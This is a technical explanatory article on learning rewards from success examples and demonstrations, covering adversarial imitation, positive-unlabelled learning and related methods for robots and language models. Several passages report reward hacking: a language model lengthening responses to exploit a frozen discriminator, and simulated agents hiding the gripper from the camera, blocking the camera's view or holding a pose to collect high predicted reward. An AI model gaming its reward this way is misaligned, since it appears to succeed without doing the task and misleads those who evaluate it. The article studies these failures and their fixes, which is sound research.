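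This f still contains the shaping described in the previous section, because it scores each action by how good it was in the original environment. To remove the shaping, AIRL splits f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) and keeps only g. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant when the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are suitably linked by possible moves. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also obtains this result by restricting the reward to depend only on the state.

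In one test, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the body to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs. The reward transferred with a considerable loss, as the new policy scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for reusing the policy that GAIL had learned on the intact ant.

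### Success examples without demonstrations

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which needs only success examples, not the demonstrations that GAIL and AIRL require. The discriminator compares these examples with states from the current policy, in the same loop. Those states supply p(s), the missing denominator in the first section's formula. *MURAL* describes the policy's state distribution as the correct source of negatives for this kind of problem.

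VICE treats success as an event with a probability in each state, and the user chooses whether the event should happen at every step, at a particular step, or at least once. This choice can change which plan is best. Suppose one plan has a 0.5 chance of success at each of two steps, and another has a 0.9 chance at the first and 0.1 at the second. If the chances are independent, the first plan is more likely to succeed at both steps (0.25 against 0.09), but the second is more likely to succeed at least once (0.91 against 0.75). Ordinary IRL corresponds to the every-step version, which is why it needs full demonstrations.

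Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained only once, on success states and states from a random policy. They also trained agents on a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it. These are the average final distances to the goal over five runs, using the every-step version:

| Task | Success states | Classifier trained once | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
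| Move through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk an ant to a point | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push an object with an arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so with the fixed classifier it made almost no progress. VICE even beat the true reward on the ant and pushing tasks, probably because the true reward gives no guidance until the agent reaches the goal region, while the discriminator's score can rise along the way. That rise is a by-product of how the network generalises, and according to *MURAL*, a classifier trained to convergence may give no learning signal. The ant results also varied widely between runs.

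### Predicting success instead of rewarding it

Setting 8 is on the way from 9 to 7, but the optimal discriminator against a random agent scores both 8 and 9 as 0, so its scores can't guide an agent from 9 to 8. Normally, a value function would rank 8 above 9. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) introduce recursive classification of examples, which learns something like a value function directly from success examples, without a separate reward.

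The classifier C(s, a) predicts whether the agent will succeed in the future, and the policy favours actions with a high C. Its odds, C/(1 − C), stand for the discounted probability of success. Success examples have a target of 1 and a weight of 1 − γ. For a move from s to s′, the algorithm looks up the odds at s′ for the action the policy would take there, calls them w, and trains C(s, a) towards

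γw / (1 + γw), with weight 1 + γw.

Expressed as odds, this target is γw, so the agent's chance of success before the move is γ times its chance afterwards. Suppose 7 is the only success and its odds are 1. With γ = 0.9, the target for turning down from 8 is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, which means odds of 0.9. The odds for turning down from 9 are then 0.81. These odds are a tenth of the values for the same settings in the previous section, and the agent can use them to choose which way to turn.

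Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the correct classifier satisfies

odds(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(e = 1 | s) + γ E[odds(s′, a′)],

where e = 1 means that the task is done. This is the usual equation for a value function, with (1 − γ)p(e = 1 | s) as the reward. The algorithm never has to compute that reward, but it does have to assume something about how the examples came about.

Suppose setting 2 worked all ten times the owner tried it, and setting 7 worked ten times out of a hundred. We would have ten success examples of each and no way to tell that setting 2 is far more reliable. Eysenbach and colleagues assume by default that the user visited states as often as they occur in the agent's data, and they point out that earlier methods such as VICE rely implicitly on the same assumption. In their example of how this can go wrong, a person tidies things onto a shelf at eye level while a robot mostly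 handles lower shelves. The robot would wrongly conclude that the eye-level shelf is more satisfactory.

Under the worst possible assumption about the user's visits, the best policy tries to reach many of the success examples, including the harder ones, so it still does well if some turn out to be mislabelled. This amounts to bringing the agent's distribution of states close to that of the examples, as measured by the squared Hellinger distance. In the dial example, the agent would use 2, 3 and 7 rather than only the nearest one.

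Given 200 success examples per task, recursive classification outperformed VICE and the other methods tested on all seven simulated manipulation tasks. It learned to pick objects from a bin and to hammer a nail, while the other methods made no progress on either task. In a task with camera images, it also learned to reach objects of sizes absent from the examples. However, its predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated, it struggled with image versions of the harder tasks, and it failed when given full expert recordings as examples. The last failure makes sense because most states in a recording come before the task is done.

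### Language models

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) applied the adversarial loop to language models in a method called PARED. GPT-5.1, rather than humans, wrote the demonstrations for the main experiments, answering each of 2,000 prompts once for an adult and once for a child. The agent was a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and each audience had its own discriminator.

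The discriminator takes eight numbers for each response as input, not the text itself: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five automatically identified topics, and the length. It is a logistic regression with 44 terms, consisting of these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward for a whole response is ln D, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The discriminator is retrained on recent responses as the model changes.

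A discriminator this simple is easy to inspect, but it can detect only differences in the averages of the 44 terms. In the dial example, a similar discriminator would take only x and x² as inputs. An agent could then choose 1 on 14 of every 45 occasions, 4 on 10 and 6 on 21. Its average setting would be 4 and its average square 20.7, exactly as in the owner's examples, so the discriminator could do no better than chance, even though the agent never chose 2, 3 or 7.

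Wiliński and colleagues report how often each trained model beat the original when a separate language model compared their responses. The table leaves out ties. "Ratings only" means training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, with no discriminator. DPO trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own saved responses.

| Training with 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate against the original model |
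|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Ratings only | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then ratings only | 73.8% |

With 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone won 57.9 per cent of comparisons and fine-tuning followed by PARED won 65.5 per cent, so PARED extracted information from the demonstrations that fine-tuning had missed. But without fine-tuning, PARED did no better than training on the ratings, which are already a kind of reward. The ranking also changed with another model, Gemma 3 4B. After fine-tuning, PARED reached 61.8 per cent on that model and training on the ratings reached 75.9 per cent. I would therefore not treat 85.8 per cent as a measure of what demonstrations alone can provide.

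Another experiment used a discriminator to choose the best of 16 responses from a different model, GPT-OSS-20B. A random demonstration scored higher than a random response from that model 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children. But the discriminator's chosen response beat a random one from the same 16 in only 58 per cent of the decided comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 responses were too similar for the choice to matter much. The discriminator had also learned what separates two writers, which may not be what separates one writer's better work from their worse work.

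Wiliński and colleagues also tested directly whether such a reward can be reused, by freezing the discriminator after its first training. The frozen discriminator gave higher scores to longer responses. The average response grew from 574 tokens (words or parts of words) in the fine-tuned model to 1,480, though the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random response from the model only 7.6 per cent of the time, yet the win rate was just 58.1 per cent. With retraining, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

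Removing length from the features worked almost as well as retraining. The frozen discriminator then led to a win rate of 83.7 per cent, and the retrained one to 84.6 per cent. So a fixed reward can be good enough when it has no easily exploited feature, but Wiliński and colleagues only knew which feature to remove after seeing the model exploit it.

### When the lighting gives the answer away

A discriminator learns whatever separates the two sets of data, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Suppose the owner photographed the dial at 2, 3 and 7 by daylight, and the agent's camera takes its pictures under a lamp. At first the discriminator can use either the setting or the light to tell the pictures apart. Once the agent chooses the right settings in the right proportions, only the light still separates them, and it does so perfectly. The discriminator then gives every picture from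 the agent a score of 0, whether the setting is good or bad, so the reward can't guide the agent.

If the agent can control the irrelevant feature, it may learn to change that feature instead, opening the curtains and leaving the dial alone. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes this outcome more generally as an agent converging on a part of the state space that may contain no meaningful behaviour.

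Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found the problem even in a simulator with fixed lighting and the same robot in both sets of data. The robot had to learn to lift a red block from 100 human demonstrations. GAIL, with some improvements, earned about 165 of a possible 200 points, but only about 30 when the researchers added irrelevant blue and green blocks. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of the 100 demonstrations. As a check, the researchers started the agent's training episodes from those same positions, so that the discriminator couldn't use them to identify the demonstrations, and performance improved a great deal.

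The discriminator's scores on new demonstrations also showed the problem. It scored the demonstrations it had trained on close to 1, but it scored 25 new ones below 0.5, as if they came from the agent. A general penalty on the discriminator is not enough here, because the discriminator must detect where the red block is to be useful, and a network that can detect the red block can also detect the other blocks.

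TRAIL addresses this with pictures that should contain no information about skill. In the first ten frames of an episode, neither the human nor the agent has done much of the task, so any difference between their pictures is probably irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator can distinguish these early frames better than chance, TRAIL reverses its training on them so that it unlearns the difference. With the extra blocks present, TRAIL scored about 180 points. It also worked when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations, as might happen with a real robot after some wear. The method depends on finding pictures that differ only in irrelevant ways, and results got worse with many more than 20 early frames, presumably because the task had started by then.

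Żołna and colleagues also ended the agent's episodes early once its scores had stayed high for several steps, so that few of its successes entered the training data. Otherwise the discriminator would keep training on examples of a correctly lifted block labelled 0. Other methods avoid this mistake by treating the agent's states as unlabelled. Ending episodes early also helped ordinary GAIL on simpler tasks.

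## Treating the agent's states as unlabelled rather than negative

GAIL assigns the label 0 (failure) to every state the agent reaches, so as the agent improves, more of its successes are labelled as failures. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning drops these labels and treats the agent's states as an unsorted mixture of good and bad. This requires the class prior η, the share of good states in the mixture. With η, we can estimate how well a classifier does on the bad states without identifying them.

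### Subtracting the successes

Let D(s) be the classifier's score for state s. The loss is −ln D(s) if we label the state good and −ln(1 − D(s)) if we label it bad. If we had labelled failures, we would minimise

η E_good[−ln D] + (1 − η) E_bad[−ln(1 − D)].

The success examples give us the first average, but we have nothing from which to compute the second. Suppose we label all the unlabelled states bad anyway and average their loss. A share η of them are good and the rest are bad, so

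E_unlabelled[−ln(1 − D)] = η E_good[−ln(1 − D)] + (1 − η) E_bad[−ln(1 − D)].

The last term is the one we want, and moving the other one across gives

(1 − η) E_bad[−ln(1 − D)] = E_unlabelled[−ln(1 − D)] − η E_good[−ln(1 − D)].

We can measure both terms on the right. The first uses the agent's states, and the second uses the success examples, which we label bad just for this calculation. If η is 0.5, the unlabelled loss is 0.60 and the examples' loss is 0.80, then the good states account for 0.40 of the 0.60, which leaves 0.20 for the failures. The complete PU loss is

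η E_good[−ln D] + E_unlabelled[−ln(1 − D)] − η E_good[−ln(1 − D)].

On the dial, let p(s) again be the share of the examples at setting s and q(s) the share of the agent's choices. The score that minimises the PU loss is ηp(s)/q(s), provided this is at most 1. This is the first section's formula for the chance of success, with η as the overall success rate. Suppose the agent picks 2, 3 or 7 half the time, each equally often, and other settings the rest of the time, so η is 1/2. At setting 3, p is 1/3 and q is 1/6, so PU learning gives a score of 1 and GAIL gives 0.67.

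This indirect estimate can be more accurate than one based on a few real failures. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a comparison of error bounds that favours PU learning when

η/√(good examples) + 1/√(unlabelled examples) < (1 − η)/√(bad examples).

With η = 0.5, 100 good examples and 59,900 unlabelled ones, the left side is 0.054, so an ordinary classifier would need about 85 labelled failures for an equally tight bound. The comparison assumes that we know η and that the classifier is not too flexible.

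### When the estimate goes below zero

The estimated loss on the failures can be negative, although a real loss of this kind cannot. Suppose the classifier scores every success example 0.55, so that their loss when labelled bad is 0.80, and the unlabelled loss is 0.30. With η = 0.5, the estimated loss on the failures is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.80 = −0.10. If half of the agent's states were good and scored as high as the examples, they would contribute 0.40 to the unlabelled loss, which is more than its total of 0.30. So either η is too high or the classifier scores the agent's successes lower than the examples.

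A flexible network can make the estimate far more negative by memorising the examples. If it scores them 0.9999 and everything else close to 0, the estimate is about −4.6. If it scores them 0.999999, the estimate falls to about −6.9. The loss has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing the examples' scores closer to 1, even though the network has learned nothing about good states it hasn't seen.

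Kiryo and colleagues' solution is to replace the estimate with

max(0, E_unlabelled[−ln(1 − D)] − η E_good[−ln(1 − D)]).

In the example above, clipping changes −0.10 to 0, which raises the total loss from 0.20 to 0.30. Their algorithm computes the estimate on small batches of data and, when the estimate falls below a tolerance −β, takes a training step that raises it. Clipping makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but they prove that, for a fixed classifier, this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

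They tested this by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The unclipped version's loss on new digits was at first lower than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits, but ended higher. The clipped version ended with the lowest loss of the three. In larger tests with 1,000 positive examples, the clipped version outperformed ordinary classifiers that had a few hundred labelled negatives on three datasets and did about as well on a fourth.

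### The examples have to be typical

The subtraction works only if the success examples are a fair sample of the good states in the mixture. Suppose the agent picks settings at random and 2, 3 and 7 are equally good, so η is 3/11. But of the owner's ten photographs, eight show 7, one shows 2 and one shows 3. At 7, the subtraction removes 0.8 × 3/11, or 0.22, although the agent spends only 0.09 of its time there. At 2 and 3, it removes 0.03 out of 0.09 each, so about 70 per cent of the agent's visits to them still count as failures. Clipping doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the total, where errors at different settings can cancel out.

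A similar problem arises when an agent succeeds in a new way. If a robot finds a grip that no demonstration shows, p is zero for the resulting states, and so is the ideal PU score. PU learning therefore stops penalising the agent for succeeding as the expert does, but doesn't reward it for succeeding in other ways.

### PU learning in the adversarial loop

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, applied this method to GAIL. They argue that GAIL's labels do little harm early in training, when nearly everything the agent does is a failure, but later push the discriminator towards irrelevant details such as the lighting. Their discriminator instead minimises

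η E_expert[−ln D(s)] + max(−β, E_agent[−ln(1 − D(s))] − η E_expert[−ln(1 − D(s))]),

which is Kiryo and colleagues' loss with the expert's states as positives and the agent's as the unlabelled mixture. (The 2019 preprint states the general form correctly, but when it writes out the logarithms it swaps the expert's and agent's data inside the maximum. The version published at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning has them the right way round.)

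This can help with the previous section's dial photographs, where the owner's were taken by daylight and the agent's by lamplight. A discriminator that scores daylight pictures 0.99 and lamplit ones 0.01 is nearly perfect by GAIL's standard. But with η = 0.5, its estimated loss on failures is 0.01 − 0.5 × 4.61, or about −2.3. The corrective step raises this estimate by increasing the scores of some lamplit pictures, lowering the scores of the daylight ones, or both. Nothing in the loss determines which lamplit pictures should score higher. We have to hope that the network scores those with the dial at 2, 3 or 7 higher because they look most like the examples. Xu and Denil acknowledge this dependence and suggest looking for network designs that generalise in the right way.

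The experiments covered three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a toy banana with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. The discriminators took only images as input, while the policies received joint and object positions directly. Agents trained on the true reward provided 50 demonstrations for walking, 50 for lifting and 200 for stacking. Each result is an average of five runs.

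Every method came close to the expert at walking. At lifting, plain GAIL learned nothing. GAIL with heavy data augmentation, such as random cropping and colour changes, did learn, but the clipped PU version learned much faster and came close to the expert. At stacking, the augmented GAIL discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The PU version did much better, though it fell short of the best possible performance. The PU version used the same augmentation, so these results don't show that changing the labels would be enough by itself.

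Xu and Denil tested the discriminators on lifting data they had kept out of training. Both kinds recognised failures. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator still classified its training demonstrations as successes, but fewer and fewer of the new ones. The PU discriminator classified every demonstration in both sets as a success. This is good evidence that GAIL had memorised its demonstrations and that PU learning prevented it on this task. In the preprint, Xu and Denil say that the change largely eliminates overfitting, but in the published version they acknowledge that some remains and that performance on the two arm tasks tends to level off and eventually decline.

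### Choosing η while the agent improves

In an ordinary PU problem, η is a fixed property of the data. Here it should rise as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept it constant throughout training. If the agent divides its successes on the dial evenly among 2, 3 and 7, the ideal scores for those settings are as follows.

| Agent's success rate | GAIL | PU with η equal to the success rate | PU with η fixed at 0.5 |
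|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With η fixed at 0.5, an agent that always succeeds gets the same score as it would from GAIL. A discriminator whose input also shows the lighting could then achieve a low loss by scoring half of the agent's successes high and half low, based on differences unrelated to the task.

Setting η too high causes a different problem. An agent that picks settings at random succeeds 27 per cent of the time. If we nevertheless set η to 0.5, a discriminator can score the good settings 0.99995 and all the others 0.95, and its clipped loss will be almost zero. This reward is close to the useless constant reward described in the first section.

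Even the correct value of η isn't always enough. Once the agent always succeeds and visits the good settings in the same proportions as the examples, η is 1 and the last two terms of the PU loss cancel. This leaves only the loss on good examples, which a constant score of 1 minimises. Xu and Denil drew their unlabelled data from a store of the agent's past experience, so early failures can still provide contrast for a while.

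In the lifting task, the discriminator classified everything as failure when η was low and as success when η was high. A value of 0.5 worked best, both for classifying the held-out data and for training the policy. By the end of training, the discriminator classified a share of the agent's states close to η as successes. I wouldn't treat this as confirmation that half of them were successes, since the loss pushes the share towards η.

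Xu and Denil tried several values of η and chose 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. Stacking got the highest value even though it was the hardest task, which suggests that η was acting more as a tuning parameter than as a success rate. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) also lists η and the clipping threshold among the settings the method's user has to choose. Choosing by trial requires a way to tell which trained agent is best. A simulator can supply the true reward for this, but someone with only good examples has no such measure.

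The data alone give only an upper bound on η. On the dial, a random agent visits 3 on 1/11 of its attempts, and 3 makes up 1/3 of the examples. So η can't exceed 3/11, or the agent would have more successes at 3 than visits to it. But η could be smaller if some visits to 3 fail for reasons we can't see. Estimating η therefore requires a further assumption, for example that at least some kinds of state are always good. Xu and Denil suggest a running estimate or a planned schedule for η as future work.

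In Kiryo and colleagues' tests on fixed datasets, small errors in η did limited damage. They tried values between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one, and underestimates generally did more harm than overestimates. On three of the four datasets, a value 10 or 20 per cent too high gave the best result, which they attribute to the extra protection against overfitting. These results may not carry over to rewards, because an agent looks for states that the classifier has wrongly scored high.

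Labelling a few failures could reduce the dependence on these choices. Xu and Denil derive a version of the loss that also uses labelled failures, but they didn't test it. *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama, 2018) presents a method for cases where the available negatives cover only some of the possible kinds. This is realistic in robotics, where an engineer might record a few dropped objects but could not anticipate every way to fail. Some demonstrations can also be bad, and *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) treats the demonstrations themselves as the unlabelled mixture.

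### Finding where a reward model is reliable

Xu and Denil also apply PU learning to a reward model trained on states with known rewards, both high and low. An agent may reach states far from these that the model wrongly scores high. They therefore trained a discriminator with the model's training states as positives and the agent's states as the unlabelled mixture. "Positive" here means that the reward model is reliable on a state, whether or not the state is good. The agent receives the model's reward where the discriminator's score is above 0.5, and no reward elsewhere.

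Without this check, the lifting agent dropped the banana but still collected a high predicted reward by moving its gripper out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, the agent blocked the camera's view of the objects. The walking figure held a walking pose without moving. The clipped PU discriminator predicted lower rewards in these situations, and the lifting and stacking agents did about as well as with the true reward. A discriminator that treated all the agent's states as unreliable worked at first on the arm tasks, then got worse. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models, a common safeguard against such errors, did not solve the problem either.

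Xu and Denil also tested both uses of PU learning when the irrelevant objects differed between the two sets of images. The objects were 5-centimetre cubes in the demonstrations and rated data, but blocks measuring 4 by 4 by 8 centimetres in the agent's environment. The PU methods outperformed their ordinary counterparts on lifting, and the agent with the reliability check stayed close to the best possible performance. The positives were no longer a fair sample, so PU learning can tolerate at least a small violation of that assumption.

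### Learning from stored recordings

If all the data come from old recordings, the share of successes no longer changes during training. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced ORIL for this setting. ORIL learns a reward from demonstrations and unlabelled recordings, uses it to score all the recorded states, and trains a policy on the scored data without letting the agent act. To limit overfitting, it trains the reward model on only half of the unlabelled recordings.

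They tested ORIL on four simulated robot-arm tasks with 8,000 recordings per task, 161 to 298 of which served as demonstrations. They set η to 0.5 throughout, although about a quarter of the recordings were successful, and used the unclipped loss. By the earlier argument, both choices risk a runaway loss, so the heavy data augmentation and the split may have been important. These are the average scores over three runs on two of the tasks.

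| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Copy all recordings | 103 | 210 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward without PU learning | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward with PU learning | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

PU learning helped on both tasks, though on the sliding task the agent was still far behind one trained on the true reward. The fixed rewards of 1 and 0, which a discriminator would give after memorising which recordings were demonstrations, did much worse. When TRAIL, the previous section's early-frame method, was used instead of PU learning, it scored 224 on the sliding task but only 178 on the stacking task, so neither method is clearly better on both tasks.

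ORIL also performed fairly well when Żołna and colleagues doubled four datasets for simulated body-control tasks by adding recordings from bad policies. On one walking task, ORIL's score barely changed, from 829 to 836, while the score for copying all recordings fell from 396 to 248. But on a humanoid running task, ORIL's score fell from 349 to 254. More unlabelled data helps only to the extent that the learned reward can identify the useful parts.

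### Copied answers as positive examples

A chatbot user who copies an answer probably liked it, but we learn much less when the user doesn't copy it, because people often read a good answer and move on. Copied answers are therefore positives and the others are unlabelled. However, the copied answers aren't typical of the good ones, because people copy useful facts more often than enjoyable conversation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that this violates the standard PU learning assumption that labelled positives are typical of all positives.

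Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to predict whether the user likes an answer and another to predict whether the user would act on liking it. A copy requires both. If the first model gives a probability y and the second gives t, the probability that the user liked an answer despite not copying it is

y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

Suppose y is 0.8. For a factual answer with t = 0.9, the probability is 0.29, so the missing copy is strong evidence against the answer. For a conversational reply with t = 0.1, the probability is 0.78, so the missing copy is very weak evidence. The method trains both models using these probabilities as soft labels, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats.

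Wang and colleagues simulated copying on three datasets that included explicit ratings of the answers. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat uncopied answers as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Unclipped PU loss | 0.255 | 0.456 | 0.604 |
| Clipped PU loss | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
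| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

On the first two datasets, most of the improvement came from no longer treating uncopied answers as bad. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns harmful content, modelling who copies what added more than the PU loss did. Wang and colleagues also used reward models trained on that dataset to train Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model. It scored 0.838 on HarmBench, a safety test, when the reward model had treated uncopied answers as bad, and 0.926 with ImplicitRM.

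ImplicitRM's loss is provably unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but data on what users copy can't guarantee that they are. If users copy a certain kind of answer 10 per cent of the time, they might always like it but rarely copy it, or rarely like it but copy it whenever they do. The formulas are also symmetrical, so swapping the two models gives the same fit to the data. Something else, such as the networks' starting values, has to determine which model learns preference. The simulated results suggest that this can work, but real logs would be a harder test, partly because people sometimes copy an answer to complain about it.

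### One good answer per question

*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses PU learning in a looser sense to train a small language model with help from a larger one. For each question, the larger model writes one answer, which serves as the positive example. The small model writes several answers, which are unlabelled, and scores each one using the larger model's answer as a reference. No person or separate reward model scores them.

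Let r be the score of one of the small model's answers minus the score it gives the larger model's answer. The weight of that answer is proportional to

σ(γr) exp(r/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and γ and τ control how sharply the weights favour better answers. Training moves the small model's relative probabilities for its own answers towards these weights. With γ = 1 and τ = 1.2, three answers with r = 0, −1 and −2 get weights of 78, 18 and 4 per cent. The method never uses η or subtracts a loss on the positives, so the guarantees for the PU loss don't apply to it.

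Kou and colleagues had another language model compare the trained models' answers with GPT-4o's. On geometry problems, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose from 61.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning to 72.4 per cent with this method. On one creative-writing task, LLaMA3-8B's rose from 48.2 to 83.4 per cent, or from 37.2 to 62.3 per cent when the comparison controlled for length. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still lost most comparisons on multiple-choice questions about images, though its win rate rose from 13.1 to 23.6 per cent.

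A more standard training method using the same kind of self-assigned scores reached only 62.8 per cent on the geometry problems, so the way the weights enter training seems to matter. But the weights always add up to 100 per cent, even when every answer is poor. If the three answers had r = −5, −6 and −7, the best would get a weight of 84 per cent, more than the answer that matched the larger model's score in the earlier example. Training on these weights teaches the small model which of its answers it scored highest, but not whether any of them is good enough.

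## Learning a value function whose local maxima are the samples

Some methods contrast the good examples with points much closer to them. Wolf, Benaim and Galanti treat each example as a local maximum that has survived some optimisation process, so a nearby alternative that never appears in the data is either impossible or worse. If the owner left the dial at 7, this assumption implies that 6.9 and 7.1 are impossible or worse, even though nobody has tried them.

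The assumption that samples are local optima under constraints fits another of Wolf and colleagues' examples more literally than the genes and houses mentioned in the first section. If we train the same neural network many times from different random starting weights, each run ends near a local optimum of the training loss, and a rule such as weight normalisation constrains all the results. For photographs, the assumption means only that a real picture is usually clearer than slightly altered versions of it.

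### Forbidden or merely worse

A point near a sample may be missing from the data because it violates the unknown constraints or because it is worse than the sample. The method models these two explanations separately, with a classifier c that predicts whether a point satisfies the constraints and a score v that measures how good it is. Every sample x must satisfy c(x) = 1, and every other permitted point x′ within a small distance of x must have v(x′) < v(x).

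On the whole-number dial, 2 and 3 are neighbours and can't both be peaks, so we now let the dial stop anywhere between 0 and 10. If c accepts 6.9, then v must be lower at 6.9 than at 7, and if v is at least as high at 6.9, then c must reject 6.9. Each function therefore provides training data for the other.

The functions v, 2v and e^v have the same peaks, so the samples can't determine which is right. Wolf and colleagues therefore replace v with a comparator h, a network that takes two points and estimates the probability that the first is at least as good as the second. They found h considerably more stable to train than v. However, its comparisons may be inconsistent. For example, h could rank 6 above 5, 5 above 4 and 4 above 6, and then no score v would match it.

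The samples determine only that v is higher at each peak than at the surrounding points, so the peak at 7 could be higher or lower than the peak at 3. Wolf and colleagues describe v as recoverable up to a monotonic transformation, but that would preserve the order of all points, which the samples don't determine.

### Multiplying the losses

For each sample x, a generator network proposes an alternative x′ that may be bad. The loss for the classifier is the average over the samples of

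−ln c(x) + [−ln(1 − c(x′))] × [−ln(1 − h(x′, x))],

where c and h are now probabilities between 0 and 1. The comparator has its own generator, which proposes x″, and its loss is the average of

−ln h(x, x) + [−ln(1 − c(x″))] × [−ln(1 − h(x″, x))].

The terms before the plus signs train c to accept the samples and h to rate each sample at least as good as itself. The products deal with the alternatives. Suppose the generator proposes 6.9 for the sample at 7. The product then has these values:

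| | h rates 6.9 as good as 7 with probability 0.9 | With probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| c accepts 6.9 with probability 0.9 | 5.30 | 0.24 |
| c accepts 6.9 with probability 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The product is large only when both networks give 6.9 a high score, so being either forbidden or worse is enough to explain its absence. If we added the two factors, the loss would stay at 2.41 when only one network gave 6.9 a low score, and training would push every alternative towards being both forbidden and worse.

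The comparator's factor also determines how strongly an alternative affects the classifier. The loss pushes c to reject 6.9 about 22 times as strongly when h is 0.9 as when h is 0.1. The useless solution from the first section, in which c and h are 1 everywhere, has an infinite loss once a generator proposes any alternative.

### Two generators of hard cases

Each generator searches for hard negatives, which are alternatives that the current networks wrongly accept. The classifier's generator only has to maximize the classifier's loss. It may propose 10 for the sample at 7, because a constraint can exclude points anywhere.

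The comparator only has to compare nearby points, so its generator has to stay close to the sample. It minimises

λ × (average distance between x and x″) − (the comparator's loss).

Wolf and colleagues set λ to 1 in every experiment, so moving an alternative one unit further away is worthwhile only if it raises the loss by more than 1. Training updates the classifier's generator, the classifier, the comparator's generator and the comparator in turn, each for one pass through the data.

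The classifier's generator can cause the same problem as GAIL's labels. If it proposes 3 for the sample at 7, the product trains c to reject 3, while the other term trains c to accept it. The product also relies on h to compare 3 with 7, although h learns from pairs that are close together.

The comparator's generator can fail by copying the sample. A copy has a distance of zero and gets high scores from both networks, so the product is large. The loss then pushes h(x, x) both up and down. If c(x) is 0.9, h(x, x) settles at about 0.30, when it should be 1.

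Wolf and colleagues assume that the generator never copies a sample exactly, but their loss doesn't prevent it. They consider a comparator that gives 1 for identical points and 0 for all other pairs, which would satisfy the loss without learning anything useful. They argue that the generator would then propose points ever closer to the sample, where smooth networks can't switch abruptly from 1 to 0.

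### Three peaks from six hidden units

Wolf and colleagues also prove that a network can sometimes describe a set of points more economically as peaks than with a classifier. Their function has a height of 1 at every sample and falls to 0 halfway between neighbours. On the dial, the zeros between samples are at 2.5 and 5, and the function has six straight pieces:

| Range | Up to 2 | 2 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 | Above 7 |
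|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | −2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

A simple network can compute this function with six hidden units, each of which outputs 0 until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. With [u]₊ for the larger of u and 0,

v(x) = −3[2 − x]₊ + 2[2.5 − x]₊ + 2[x − 2.5]₊ − 2.5[x − 3]₊ + [x − 5]₊ − 1.5[x − 7]₊.

At 7, for example, this gives 9 − 10 + 2 = 1. In general, 2m hidden units are enough for m peaks, and any network of this type needs at least 2m − 1.

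The formula printed in the paper mistakenly uses a slope of size 2/(gap) on the way down from one sample but 1/(gap) on the way up to the next. Between samples at 3 and 7, the function would fall to 0 at 5 and then jump to 0.5, which no such network can represent. Both slopes should have size 2/(gap), and the theorem holds with this correction.

The classifier in the comparison has to output 1 at the samples and 0 at almost every other point. Between two samples, its output has to fall, stay at 0 and rise again, which takes at least three pieces. It also needs at least two pieces beyond each outermost sample. For the dial, that makes at least ten pieces, which require at least nine hidden units. In general, m samples require at least 3m hidden units.

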